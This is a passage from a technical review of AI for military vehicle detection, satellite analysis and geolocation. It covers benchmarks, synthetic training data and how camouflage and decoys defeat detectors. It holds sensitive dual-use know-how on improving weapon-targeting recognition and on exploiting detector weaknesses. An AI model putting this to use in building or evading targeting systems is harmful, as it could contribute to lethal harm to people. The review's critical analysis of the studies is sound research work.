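| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.6% | 64.9% | 72.5% | 66.1% | 30.7% |
| CLIP | 14.4% | 17.1% | 18.4% | 14.2% | 1.4% |

Guessing among eight types would give 12.5%, so the three large models clearly had some ability to recognize military vehicles, and CLIP had very little. Beyond 2,000 meters their accuracy fell by half or more. Without a human score for the same images, it is hard to tell how much of this drop is due to brittleness and how much is due to distant vehicles covering very few pixels.

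The list of labels raised GPT-4o's score at 1,000 meters by only about two points, or five when the model also reasoned about features. It lowered the scores of some smaller models. Phi-3.5-Vision, reasoning about vehicles at 2,000 meters, fell from 59.4% to 41.8% when given the list.

The list may have raised scores only slightly partly because the free answers were scored generously. These answers often differed from the official labels, so the team matched each label to the word that came up most often for that type of vehicle. This way, a model that always calls a self-propelled howitzer a "tank" could get full credit. The scores with a list are therefore a better guide to whether a model can tell the types apart.

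The thermal images came from a driving dataset, so they test the models on thermal imagery but not on military equipment. The best score was 64.9%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a list and reasoning. The large models' advantage over the detector was also smaller on thermal images than on color or grayscale ones, which fits the warning from Hofmeijer and colleagues about models trained on color images. A third set had 200 simulated desert scenes with rain added. In one very degraded scene, GPT-4o called a tank a boat, citing a curved hull and surrounding water.

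The published figures are oddly uniform. With free answers, all 13 models scored 5.97 to 6.05 points higher on the desert scenes than on the driving images, and rain then lowered every model's score by 2.96 to 3.03 points. Nine of the 13 also scored almost exactly nine points higher on military vehicles at 1,000 meters than on the driving images. Models as different as GPT-4o and CLIP would not normally gain and lose nearly the same amounts on unrelated pictures, and the paper does not explain the pattern. Until somebody repeats the experiment, its exact numbers deserve little weight, especially those for rain.

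### Finding vehicles in unpublished images

Software must find a vehicle before it can name it. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested how well software finds targets in images that no public model can have trained on. A European defense project recorded the images and shared them only among its partners, which include the Dutch research organization TNO and several arms makers. The 3,316 video frames show people, civilian cars and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks. Drones filmed some of the frames at a military site in France, and ground cameras filmed the rest near Kongsberg in Norway. Some scenes have snow or rain, and trees hide some of the vehicles.

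The team took eight families of detector that developers had trained on everyday pictures. The task was easier than target recognition normally is, because the detectors only had to find each object and call it a person or a vehicle. A detection counts if the predicted box $A$ overlaps the correct box $B$ by enough:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The looser of the two measures counts a detection as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. The stricter one averages the results at ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Both combine the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so a score of 30% does not mean that it found 30% of the vehicles.

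On the looser measure, the best detector, RT-DETR, scored 29.3%. Some of the apparent failures would hardly matter to an operator. The detectors had learned from civilian vehicles and sometimes left a tank's gun barrel outside the box. If a tank is 7 meters long without its barrel and 9.5 with it, then in a side view, a box of the right height that omits the barrel has an overlap of 7/9.5, or 0.74. That passes the looser test but only five of the ten thresholds in the stricter one. Omitted barrels cannot explain most of the low scores, however, because the scores are low on the looser measure too.

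Scores depended heavily on an object's size in the image. On the stricter measure, RT-DETR scored 54.9% on objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels and 7.7% on those smaller than 32 × 32. No detector reached 10% on small objects seen from the air, which are mostly what a drone at a safe height would see. The team processed every frame at 640 × 640 pixels, and cutting large frames into tiles might have preserved more detail.

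Further training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities helped in one setting and hurt in the other:

| RT-DETR, largest version tested | Filmed from the air | Filmed from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 18.7% | 29.7% |
| After training on civilian drone footage | 25.8% | 21.9% |

Labeled data from the right viewpoint therefore helped even though they contained no tanks. The loss on ground footage resembles what happened when OpenAI fitted CLIP to ImageNet. However, all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so location may partly explain the difference between the columns.

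The comparison offers only modest support for web-scale pretraining. YOLO-World combines an older detector, YOLOv8, with CLIP's text encoder and training on captioned pictures. Its largest version scored 27.1%, three points more than the largest YOLOv8, but RT-DETR scored higher still without training on captions. Ranasinghe and colleagues relied on YOLO-World to detect the objects that GPT-4o then identified. In this comparison it scored 15.8% on aerial footage, and GPT-4o cannot identify a tank that YOLO-World misses.

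Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not train any detector on such images, so the experiment does not show how much labeled military images would help or how many would be needed. They also did not test general vision-language models such as GPT-4o, but suggest doing so in future work.

### Counting objects and identifying their type

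General models have had a broader test on satellite images. Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RRS-10K*, half of them from China's National University of Defense Technology, assembled 10,738 images of military sites in 24 countries and asked 43 vision-language models questions about them. The models had no training for the task. Their scores varied widely with the type of question:

| Task | Best model | Average of 43 models |
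|---|---|---|
| Name the general type of site, such as port or airfield | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| Name a narrower type, such as a particular kind of radar site | 87.9% | 54.0% |
| Decide whether a described object is present | 86.8% | 50.3% |
| Work out what a facility is used for | 66.7% | 28.7% |
| Count objects | 63.5% | 40.9% |
| Draw a box around a described object | 49.9% | 4.7% |

The high scores for naming sites should be discounted somewhat, because most questions were multiple choice and often left out the most confusable wrong answers. Lai and colleagues used CLIP to rank the possible wrong answers by how well they matched the picture, then dropped both the worst and the best matches. Analysts get no list of options and have to rule out the confusable alternatives themselves. In a Google study, *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval*, Hachnochi, Jaber and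 colleagues (2026) similarly criticize common satellite benchmarks for rewarding the use of broad cues such as "green means farmland". Analysts more often want to find something specific, such as two boats close together.

The scores for drawing boxes may be unfair in the other direction. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average over all tasks but scored zero on this one, as did several large Qwen models. These zeros look more like a mismatch in coordinate format than a complete inability to locate objects. GPT-5.4 came first with 49.9%, but it may have had an advantage because Lai and colleagues used it to draft the object descriptions. Human annotators checked the descriptions, though the wording may still have suited GPT-5.4.

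RRS-10K has few questions about exact types of equipment. In *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model*, Tanner (2026) and his team at the data company Innodata tested how well nine models could count and identify aircraft in 300 satellite images. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted correctly almost 88% of the time, and most of the others scored between 74% and 80%. When the models had to sort the aircraft into seven categories, Gemini fell to about 55% and most of the others to between 25% and 33%.

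One of the worst confusions was between large and small civil transport aircraft. Tanner attributes this to the lack of an internal model of the physical world. A simpler explanation is that nobody told the models the scale of the image. A Boeing 737 is about 40 meters long, so it should span roughly 130 pixels at 0.3 meters per pixel, but a model can't make this calculation without the scale. Satellite operators know the scale, so software could supply it with every image. Tanner's team has begun to test such prompts and reports early signs of improvement. If the improvement holds up, part of the apparent shortage of training data is a shortage of context, which is much easier to fix.

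MBZUAI's *Satellites are speaking a visual language that today’s AI doesn’t quite get* (2025) describes GEOBench-VLM, a test of 13 older models in which counting accuracy fell steadily as objects became more crowded. The models missed small objects and confused neighboring ones. A model that correctly counts five bombers on an apron may therefore still be unreliable at counting several hundred trucks in a depot.

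A model used in ground combat may need to tell a tank from a lighter infantry fighting vehicle. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested four models small enough to run on a laptop, using clips from the video game *Battlefield 6*. The models told the two vehicles apart 55% to 90% of the time. The test used only 20 clips, so a score of 90% means 18 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Game footage is also cleaner than a real drone feed, and pictures of popular games are common on the web, so the models may have seen similar images in training.

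The same experiment also tested whether models could tell if a vehicle had already been destroyed, a judgment for which labeled examples are especially rare. The smallest Qwen model was right 97.5% of the time. Gemma3-12B scored 70% overall but was strongly biased toward judging vehicles destroyed. It recognized every wreck but also called 60% of the working vehicles wrecks. A force that used Gemma3-12B to avoid wasting munitions on wrecks would leave most of the enemy's working vehicles alone.

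Fine-tuning on labeled images can make a general model highly accurate on a narrow task. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* reports 98% accuracy after fine-tuning on 3,112 labeled radar images, about 280 for each of 11 types of target. Narrow networks do at least as well on the usual MSTAR test, so the result shows that a general model can learn the task, but not that it needs fewer labels. Developers of satellite software have mostly concluded that they also need their own data. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual method is now to fine-tune a general model on satellite images with text, and that the quality of those data matters more than the design of the model. Hachnochi and colleagues trained their model on more than 200 million examples, many with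 captions written by another model.

### Equipment missing from the list

Every list of labels is incomplete, and an opponent's newest equipment is the most likely to be missing from it. This is called the open-set problem. A model like CLIP compares an image with each label and calculates a similarity $s_i$. It then converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/t}}$$

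Here $t$ is a small constant that exaggerates the differences between similarities. Suppose $t$ is 0.01, the list contains only "tank" and "truck", and an image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.22. The model labels the image "tank" with 95% confidence. If the image shows something quite different and the similarities are 0.15 and 0.12, the model still labels it "tank" with 95% confidence, because only the difference between them affects the result. This may be why the Air Force program gave wrong answers with such high confidence.

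Training on billions of pictures does not remove this problem, because the limit is the user's list of labels, not the training data. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* by giving six models each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with the correct label on the list and once without it. Every answer in the second case was wrong by design, so they tested whether the models' confidence would reveal the error.

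It mostly did not. With the confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, only about half of the accepted answers were right. Raising the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were right meant rejecting at least 88% of the correct ones. These figures depend on the proportion of unknown objects, which was artificially high in this test. That proportion could be lower at the front, or much higher in the first week of a war.

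Two obvious remedies did not work. Rejecting images whose raw similarity to every label was low worked less well than using the probabilities as a warning sign. Adding many more labels to reduce the number of unknown objects led to more mistakes, because a longer list also contains more labels that a familiar object can be confused with.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Barkley and colleagues gave a detector the single label "military tank", and it applied the label to supply trucks and excavators. The small vision-language models then checked the same frames and rejected 80% to 100% of these false alarms. However, the trucks and excavators were familiar objects that the second model could name, and equipment that is new to both models is a harder case.

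Models that respond in sentences can at least answer that an object is unfamiliar, and Ranasinghe and colleagues included "novel" as an option for this reason. But they report no results for vehicles missing from the list. RRS-10K comes somewhat closer to testing this ability, with questions about facilities that are not in the picture. Many models did very well on these, including a small Qwen model that scored 98.7%. The same model scored only 52.2% when it had to decide whether a described object was present, so it may have tended to answer "no". A useful test would mix known and unknown vehicles and report both how often a model labels known vehicles "novel" and how often it gives unknown vehicles a known label.

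### Recognizing places, and familiarity with published images

When a model is used in a new theater, broad training should help most with knowledge of places, because web photographs cover much more of the world than any military collection. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a September 2026 test of this, in which the company asked models to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs had been taken, using only the picture. The company had removed photographs that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest across all continents.

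| Model | Median error | Photographs placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images, have a median error of 151 km. They saw different pictures from the models and could move around in the scene, so the comparison is rough. Still, the best models appear to be at least as good as human experts, without any training for the task.

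In one example, the models had to locate a pub called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 confused it with a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand and guessed Melbourne and Wellington, respectively. This is another case of the rare-object problem, in which a weaker model tends to mistake a rare thing for a common one that looks like it.

The Flickr photographs have been public for years, so a model might have remembered some of them. Anthropic repeated the experiment with photographs from after the models' training cutoff and found similar results, so memory of individual pictures probably doesn't explain the models' performance. In a related test, models had to locate people from old tweets. To check for memory, Anthropic gave them only the users' pseudonyms, and none did better than always guessing New York. Shaya's experiment with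 blanked-out vehicles follows the same logic.

A new photograph of a familiar street is a weaker test than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. Buildings, plants and road markings in the later pictures also appeared in earlier ones, so the result shows that models can apply what they know about places to new pictures of them. It does not show whether they can still do this when shelling has flattened the buildings or an army has removed the road signs. Anthropic adds that its tests mostly represent a search for people in large urban areas, and do not reproduce finding a precise location in near real time on a sparsely populated battlefield. The median error was 37 km, which is small enough to narrow an analyst's search to a district but far too large for aiming a weapon.

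The same distinction applies to images of equipment. The European footage was new to the detectors, but pictures of T-72 tanks were already on the web, so good results would have shown that a model could recognize known vehicles in new pictures. RRS-10K has new questions about images from sources such as Google Earth, and Tanner's aircraft come from a public dataset, so models may have seen either set of images during pretraining. Low scores are therefore stronger evidence than high ones, because familiarity can only have helped. To test a model on new equipment, researchers would need pictures of a vehicle that had not appeared in any published image before the model's training ended.

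### Planning from maps and orders

Armed forces also want general models to read maps and orders, a task for which there are few labeled examples of any kind. Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Mil-SCORE*, a group that includes researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, built a benchmark from an unclassified training scenario. Military experts wrote questions about its maps, orders and unit locations. The model has to find the right files, open them and combine what they contain. The team tested four models on 60 questions, 20 at each level:

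| Questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, one step | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| One source, several steps | 60% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Several sources | 75% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| All 60 questions | 58.3% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 21.7% |

These scores are a poor measure of planning ability. To limit costs, the team stopped each attempt after ten steps and marked unfinished ones as wrong. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, came first, probably because it opened files immediately while some newer models used up their steps describing what they intended to do. A higher limit could change the order completely.

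GPT-4o and Gemini did worst on the easiest questions. Palnitkar and colleagues explain that these questions sounded trivial, so the models often answered from general knowledge without opening the files. Broad pretraining hurt their performance on these questions. A model may know how far apart two battalions usually are, but the commander needs to know where these two are now, which only the map shows. All 60 questions also come from one scenario, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model could plan equally well for a different theater.

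## Experiments with synthetic training data

Developers who cannot collect enough labeled images can generate them. A program that renders a tank also records which tank it drew and where, so every image comes with its label. The drawback is the synthetic-to-real gap, the accuracy a model loses when it trains on synthetic images and then runs on real ones.

Hofmeijer and colleagues, in their review for the Dutch and Swedish defense laboratories TNO and FOI, describe two uses of synthetic data and one problem with it. It can widen the range of conditions in training. It can also help show how a single condition affects a model, because a tester can add fog to a scene while keeping everything else fixed, which is hardly possible outdoors. The problem is that synthetic data differs from real data, which is another case of distribution shift. Researchers have used synthetic data much less for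 this kind of testing than for training. Some have used generated test images to estimate accuracy in conditions for which they had few real ones, but the reliability of such an estimate depends on the quality of the images.

### Ways to make an image

The main methods differ in what they let a developer change:

| Method | What it can vary | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics simulation | Viewpoint, distance, background, paint and fittings, all set exactly | Needs a 3D model of each vehicle; fine texture varies less than in real photographs |
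| Inserting objects into real scenes | How often a rare vehicle appears, and where | The scenes are still the ones somebody has photographed |
| Generating whole images from text | Weather, light, terrain, dust | Weak control of viewpoint; mistakes in specialized equipment |
| Editing real photographs | One feature at a time, such as camouflage | Keeps the original viewpoint; can distort the vehicle |
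| Translating visible light to infrared | The apparent sensor | A color picture does not show what is hot |

The last four now mostly rely on generative models, which are pretrained on huge collections of web images. A developer who uses one therefore depends on broad pretraining for the training data as well as the features.

### Simulated vehicles and a few photographs

In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to find and identify 15 types of military vehicle, including three howitzers and four vehicles that they class as battle tanks. They rendered 12,000 images, 800 of each type, from 3D models supplied by the Dutch Ministry of Defense. They also collected real photographs from the web and used 2, 8 or 24 of each type for training.

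One detector, Mask R-CNN, had been pretrained on a standard set of everyday photographs. The other, Grounding DINO, is a foundation model pretrained on much more data, including text. The scores are mean average precision on real photographs, averaged over ten overlap thresholds:

| Training data | Mask R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 33.8% | 33.7% |
| 2 photographs per type | 27.2% | 23.7% |
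| Simulated images and 2 photographs | 55.9% | 52.9% |
| 8 photographs per type | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Simulated images and 8 photographs | 69.1% | 80.2% |
| 24 photographs per type | 72.2% | 85.6% |
| Simulated images and 24 photographs | 76.2% | 90.1% |

Mask R-CNN performed about as well with two photographs of each type plus the simulated images as with eight photographs of each type alone. The 12,000 simulated images therefore replaced roughly 90 real ones. That is a small gain if photographs are easy to find, but it could matter to an army that has only two pictures of an opponent's new howitzer.

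Grounding DINO was no better than the older detector when it had only simulated images, or only two photographs per type. Its advantage appeared with eight photographs per type and reached 13 points with 24. Broad pretraining helped the model make better use of real examples here, but did not close the synthetic-to-real gap. With 360 labeled photographs in all, Grounding DINO scored 86%, which is good evidence against the data-hunger objection for color cameras. The test photographs came from the same web search as the training ones, so this result does not show how well the model would perform in a new theater.

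The gap was widest when the detector had to tell similar vehicles apart. In earlier work, the same group had trained a detector only on simulated images and scored 76% on four vehicles that look quite different. With 15 types, many of them similar, training only on simulated images gave 34%. Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, came close to a perfect score on an in-house set of vehicles by starting from a strong pretrained detector and preserving what it had learned from real images. That score means little without information on how similar the vehicles were.

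Heslinga and colleagues also made a much less varied simulated set of the same size, with 4 backgrounds instead of 100, three distances, four headings and one paint scheme per vehicle. With two photographs per type, Mask R-CNN scored 40.6% with this set and 55.9% with the varied one. With 24 photographs, the less varied set did not improve the score. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which more variety helped more than greater realism.

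### Pictures from a generative model

Good 3D models take time to build, and the measurements may not be available for a vehicle that an opponent has barely shown. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, tried using diffusion models instead. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until the result fits a text description. Such models can draw a generic armored vehicle but do not reliably draw a particular type.

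The team therefore adapted one, FLUX, separately to each of the same 15 vehicles, using LoRA and either 8 or 24 photographs per vehicle. A language model wrote new scene descriptions, and FLUX produced 150 pictures of each type. The detector trained on these pictures and on the same photographs, so the method used no extra real data. These scores use the looser measure, with a single overlap threshold of 0.5:

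| Training data | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Photographs and generated pictures | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Photographs and generated pictures guided by 3D outlines | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Photographs and 3D simulation | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Photographs, 3D simulation and guided pictures | 82.7% | 89.3% |

Training on eight photographs per vehicle type plus all the synthetic images worked as well as training on 24 photographs per type alone. But when photographs were scarcest, the plain generated images helped only about half as much as the simulated ones. A likely reason is that FLUX had learned a great deal about dust, sunlight and terrain in pretraining, but nothing about the back of a vehicle that the eight photographs showed only from the front.

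FLUX also failed to follow many instructions about viewpoint. When asked for a vehicle partly hidden behind boulders and seen from a front three-quarter angle, it tended to draw a frontal or slightly angled view in the open. The team corrected this by giving it outlines taken from 3D models, which meant that 3D models were needed again. The outlines helped less with 24 photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that FLUX's usual frontal close-ups happen to resemble the test photographs. If so, the outlines might have helped more in a test on drone footage.

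Synthetic training data did not reduce the need for real images to select and test the detector. In the setting with eight photographs per type, the detector trained on 120 real images, while the team used 150 to choose the best version and 449 to test it.

### Painting camouflage onto photographs

A generative model can also edit a photograph to imitate a condition that the collection lacks. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) did this for camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They fine-tuned Grounding DINO on 360 photographs of the 15 vehicles without camouflage. It scored 86.6% on similar photographs, but 56.8% on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The pictures were mostly close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to find, so the score fell mainly because the model confused one vehicle type with another.

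They then used two image-editing models, Qwen and FLUX.2, to add foliage, nets or multi-spectral camouflage (a covering designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor) to the training photographs. As a control, they drew plain black bars across the same photographs.

| Added to training | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8% | 54.1% | 60.4% | 75.4% |
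| Black bars | 62.6% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| FLUX.2 edits | 61.4% | 59.1% | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen edits | 69.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen edits, after fine-tuning Qwen | 67.5% | 68.9% | 74.3% | 76.5% |

Training on Qwen's edits recovered 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage, and accuracy on vehicles without camouflage hardly changed. The black bars recovered almost six points, so a good part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles, and the rest depended on realism. FLUX.2's edits followed the instructions less closely and did no better overall than the bars.

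Multi-spectral camouflage was the exception. The edits appeared to make the detector slightly worse at it, although repeated runs varied by about as much as the difference. Stein and colleagues think that web images show plenty of leaves and nets but very little multi-spectral camouflage, so the editor had not learned what it looks like. Nobody had photographed the same vehicle with and without this camouflage, so they used Qwen to remove it from 14 real photographs, then fine-tuned Qwen on the 14 pairs to put it back. The detector's score on multi-spectral camouflage rose to 76.5% when edited images made up a quarter of the training data and to 79.8% when they made up half, but the larger share lowered its overall score to 64.9%.

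The multi-spectral test covered only four of the vehicle types, while the other tests covered seven, so its scores cannot be compared with the others. All the results come from one detector.

### From visible light to heat

A shortage of web data should matter most for radar and second most for thermal cameras. Color drone footage is plentiful, so Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, tried to turn it into infrared footage. They trained several image-translation models on matching color and infrared images from three public drone datasets. They then applied the models to color images from two other datasets, whose infrared images had not been used in training. One of these datasets was similar to the first three, while the other came from drones flying much lower, at 5 to 20 meters.

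A detector trained on infrared images from the first three datasets also received the new pictures, in different forms. It had only to find vehicles, whatever their type:

| Added from the new dataset | Similar dataset | Low-flying dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Color pictures | 57.1% | 30.1% |
| The same pictures in grayscale | 59.3% | 33.7% |
| The same pictures translated to infrared | 60.0% | 37.3% |
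| Grayscale and translated pictures | 62.4% | 40.2% |
| Real infrared pictures | 67.5% | 52.3% |

The first and last rows make it possible to express each result as the share of the loss that a method recovers:

$$R = \frac{s_{made} - s_{none}}{s_{real} - s_{none}}$$

Here $s_{made}$ is the score with the made images, $s_{none}$ the score without them and $s_{real}$ the score with real infrared images. Grayscale conversion, which any photo program can do, recovered 51% on the similar dataset and 30% on the low-flying one. Translation recovered 55% and 44%, and using both methods recovered 69% and 55%. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the detector the new scenes and viewpoints, and imitating heat mattered more when the new dataset was less familiar.

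Translation from color to infrared is limited because color images don't show how warm a vehicle is. A tank that has just driven 20 kilometers and one that has stood cold all night may look identical in color but completely different in infrared. Translators can only estimate the infrared appearance from the vehicles in their training data. One translator tested, an adapted image editor, also moved vehicles slightly, so the original labels no longer matched their positions, and the detector performed worse than it did with no new images.

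The method also needs labeled color pictures from the new setting to translate. It would suit a force that has flown over a region by day and now wants to detect vehicles there at night, but not one that has never flown there.

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), from the Estonian company Marduk Technologies and TNO, had no matching color footage and built their scenes from scratch. They used a generative model to draw infrared-like backgrounds from descriptions of web photographs, then placed glowing quadcopters in front of them with graphics software, producing 20,000 images with nearly 30,000 drones. They compared training on these images with training on just 100 real thermal images, and tested every detector on 3,000 other real ones.

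All but one of the detector families did better when trained on the 100 real images than on the 20,000 synthetic ones. The exception, Faster R-CNN, learned almost nothing from the 100 real images and scored 1.2%. Every detector did better when trained on the synthetic images and then the real ones than on the real ones alone, and the best score from this two-stage training was 71.3%. Adding pictures of birds to both stages raised that to 72.3%, a difference too small to trust from single runs. The test contained no birds, so it could not show whether the detector had stopped mistaking them for drones.

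Liiv and colleagues also measured how the real and synthetic images differed. Real drones heat unevenly, with hot motors and cold arms, and sharpness varied more than four times as much across them as across the smooth synthetic drones. The synthetic backgrounds, however, were too varied. Real thermal scenes often fade toward a uniform gray as objects reach similar temperatures, while the generated ones were full of crisp foliage and terrain. Variety is apparently less useful in features that the real sensor would not record.

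### Training a radar classifier only on simulations

SAMPLE, a public radar dataset, allows a stricter test. It pairs real radar images of ten types of vehicle with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. In the version called K=0, a model trains only on the simulated images and then classifies the real ones. Inkawhich included it among his ten tasks:

| Model | Nearest neighbor | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
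|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, photographs only | 20.6% | 58.8% | 56.5% |
| SARATR-X | 48.3% | 84.9% | 89.0% |
| p1, other radar images | 59.5% | 67.9% | 72.4% |
| p3, as p1 plus ATRNet-STAR | 72.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |

DINOv2's accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. When Inkawhich plotted its features, the images fell into two groups, simulated and real, instead of ten groups by vehicle. Accuracy was low because the nearest-neighbor classifier could compare each real image only with simulated ones. All of those were far away in these features, so the closest one was a poor guide to the vehicle. Further pretraining on radar images, without labels, brought many of the simulated and real images of each vehicle together.

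A fourth model, p4, had the best nearest-neighbor score, 73.9%. Most of its improvement over p1 came from ATRNet-STAR's 68,000 unlabeled images of civilian vehicles. Inkawhich reports a gain of 15 points from these images, but one of the two models he compares had also been pretrained on SAMPLE's simulated images. The cleaner comparison, between p1 and p3, shows a gain of 13.4 points. Adding the simulated images to pretraining made almost no difference, though there were only about 1,300 of them. Real images, even of the wrong vehicles, were apparently more useful than simulated ones for learning how a real radar image looks.

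SARATR-X has the highest score on this task, 89.0%. When left unchanged, its features did worse than p1's with a nearest-neighbor classifier but much better with a multi-layer probe (81.1% against 54.5%). However, its pretraining data included unlabeled images from MSTAR, which contains at least five of SAMPLE's ten vehicles. An army could not count on having real radar images, labeled or not, of equipment an opponent has kept hidden.

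Inkawhich and others reached almost 95% on SAMPLE in 2021 without a foundation model, by combining methods that help ordinary networks generalize. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the French defense ministry, notes this result but describes the dataset as far too favorable. All its images come from a 70° arc around the vehicle, which leaves out the views from directly ahead and from the side. Its makers also matched the 3D models to the actual vehicles in great detail, which nobody could do for an enemy's vehicles.

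Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) showed in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that accuracy depends heavily on how closely the simulated images match the real ones. They stopped aligning the real images with the simulated ones and added real images of T-72s and BMP-2s that differed somewhat from the 3D models. The accuracy of the best combination of methods fell from 89% to 66%, even though the 3D models still matched the real vehicles for three quarters of the simulated training data.

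The 2026 study made the task more realistic. The team downloaded one 3D model of each of MSTAR's ten vehicles from the internet and did not adjust the models to fit the test. Their simulator produced 21,600 images, covering the full circle around each vehicle, in about seven minutes on one graphics card. An ordinary network trained on these images correctly identified the vehicle in about 86% of MSTAR's real images, compared with about 99% for networks trained on real images.

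### What the makers of a simulator leave out

One objection to synthetic data is that a simulator can vary only what its makers thought of. Camus and colleagues measured the effect of one such factor, the ground beneath a vehicle. Radar pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground, which changes how the vehicle looks to the radar. Accuracy was 77.9% when the simulation left out these bounces, 79.4% when it included them with perfectly flat ground, and 86.4% with the best of nine rough surfaces. A developer who had never considered the ground would have lost about 8.5 percentage points, with no sign in the simulated data that something was missing.

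To fix this, the team simulated 30 versions of the ground for every image in under four hours. A network trained on a mixture of the nine surfaces did as well as one trained on the best of them, so the team didn't need to know in advance what the real ground was like. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, instead combined two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways. This gave almost 88%, perhaps because each simulator included some of what the other left out.

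Defenders of synthetic data can also reply that developers need not foresee each condition exactly. Domain randomization varies light, texture, background and pose far beyond what is realistic, and aims to make the training data so broad that real conditions fall within their range. The black bars partly support this argument. They do not resemble real camouflage, yet they helped against leaves and nets, though not against multi-spectral camouflage.

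Generative models offer a stronger reply, because they add details that no developer specified. A prompt that mentions a passing truck may yield dust, haze and long shadows, all learned from web images. This widens the range of training images with far less work than modeling each effect by hand, but the range is still limited roughly to what the generator's own training data cover. Qwen could paint leaves from a text description but needed real examples of multi-spectral camouflage, just as CLIP's skill with drawings depended heavily on the drawings it had seen. A generator should be a good substitute for missing photographs of common conditions, such as an army's own vehicles in snow, but it has no examples to draw on for a vehicle or covering that has never appeared in public.

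Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that developers can ever close the gap completely, because some real-world variation is unpredictable. They also say it is unclear why a few real images help so much. One explanation they offer is that a model trained only on synthetic images learns to rely on rendering flaws, and that a handful of photographs is enough to correct this.

Real images also help developers discover what synthetic data is missing. Stein and colleagues had 69 photographs of real multi-spectral camouflage to test on, so they discovered that their edits did not help against it. A synthetic test set made with the same editor would have contained the same unconvincing camouflage, and the detector would probably have passed.

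## Tests with camouflage, decoys and jamming

A model that copes well with weather, new terrain and unusual viewing angles may still do badly against an opponent who wants it to fail. Unlike the weather, an opponent hiding a vehicle looks for the covering that confuses the detector most, and can try another if the first one fails.

### Shift chosen by an opponent

An ordinary test measures average accuracy. If $a(c)$ is a model's accuracy in condition $c$ and $p(c)$ is how often that condition occurs, the average is the first of these two quantities. Against an opponent who knows the model's weaknesses, the second matters more:

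$$A_{average} = \sum_c p(c)\,a(c) \qquad\qquad A_{opponent} = \min_{c \in C} a(c)$$

Here $C$ is the set of conditions that the opponent can create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector faces 20 equally common conditions and is right 95% of the time in 19 of them, but only 10% of the time when a certain kind of net covers the vehicle. Its average accuracy is about 91%. If more varied training data raise the other 19 scores to 99%, the average rises to almost 95%, but the detector is still right only 10% of the time against an opponent who uses such nets.

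Opponents also have limits. They cannot control the weather, camouflage nets cost money, and they have to discover a weakness before they can use it. Testers have to search for weaknesses too, because a random sample of ordinary images may not reveal them. A successful search proves that the system has a weakness, but after a failed search, a more patient opponent may still find one.

Armed forces are planning such attacks. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military writing that recommends attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. The Chinese writing suggests, for example, using coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another.

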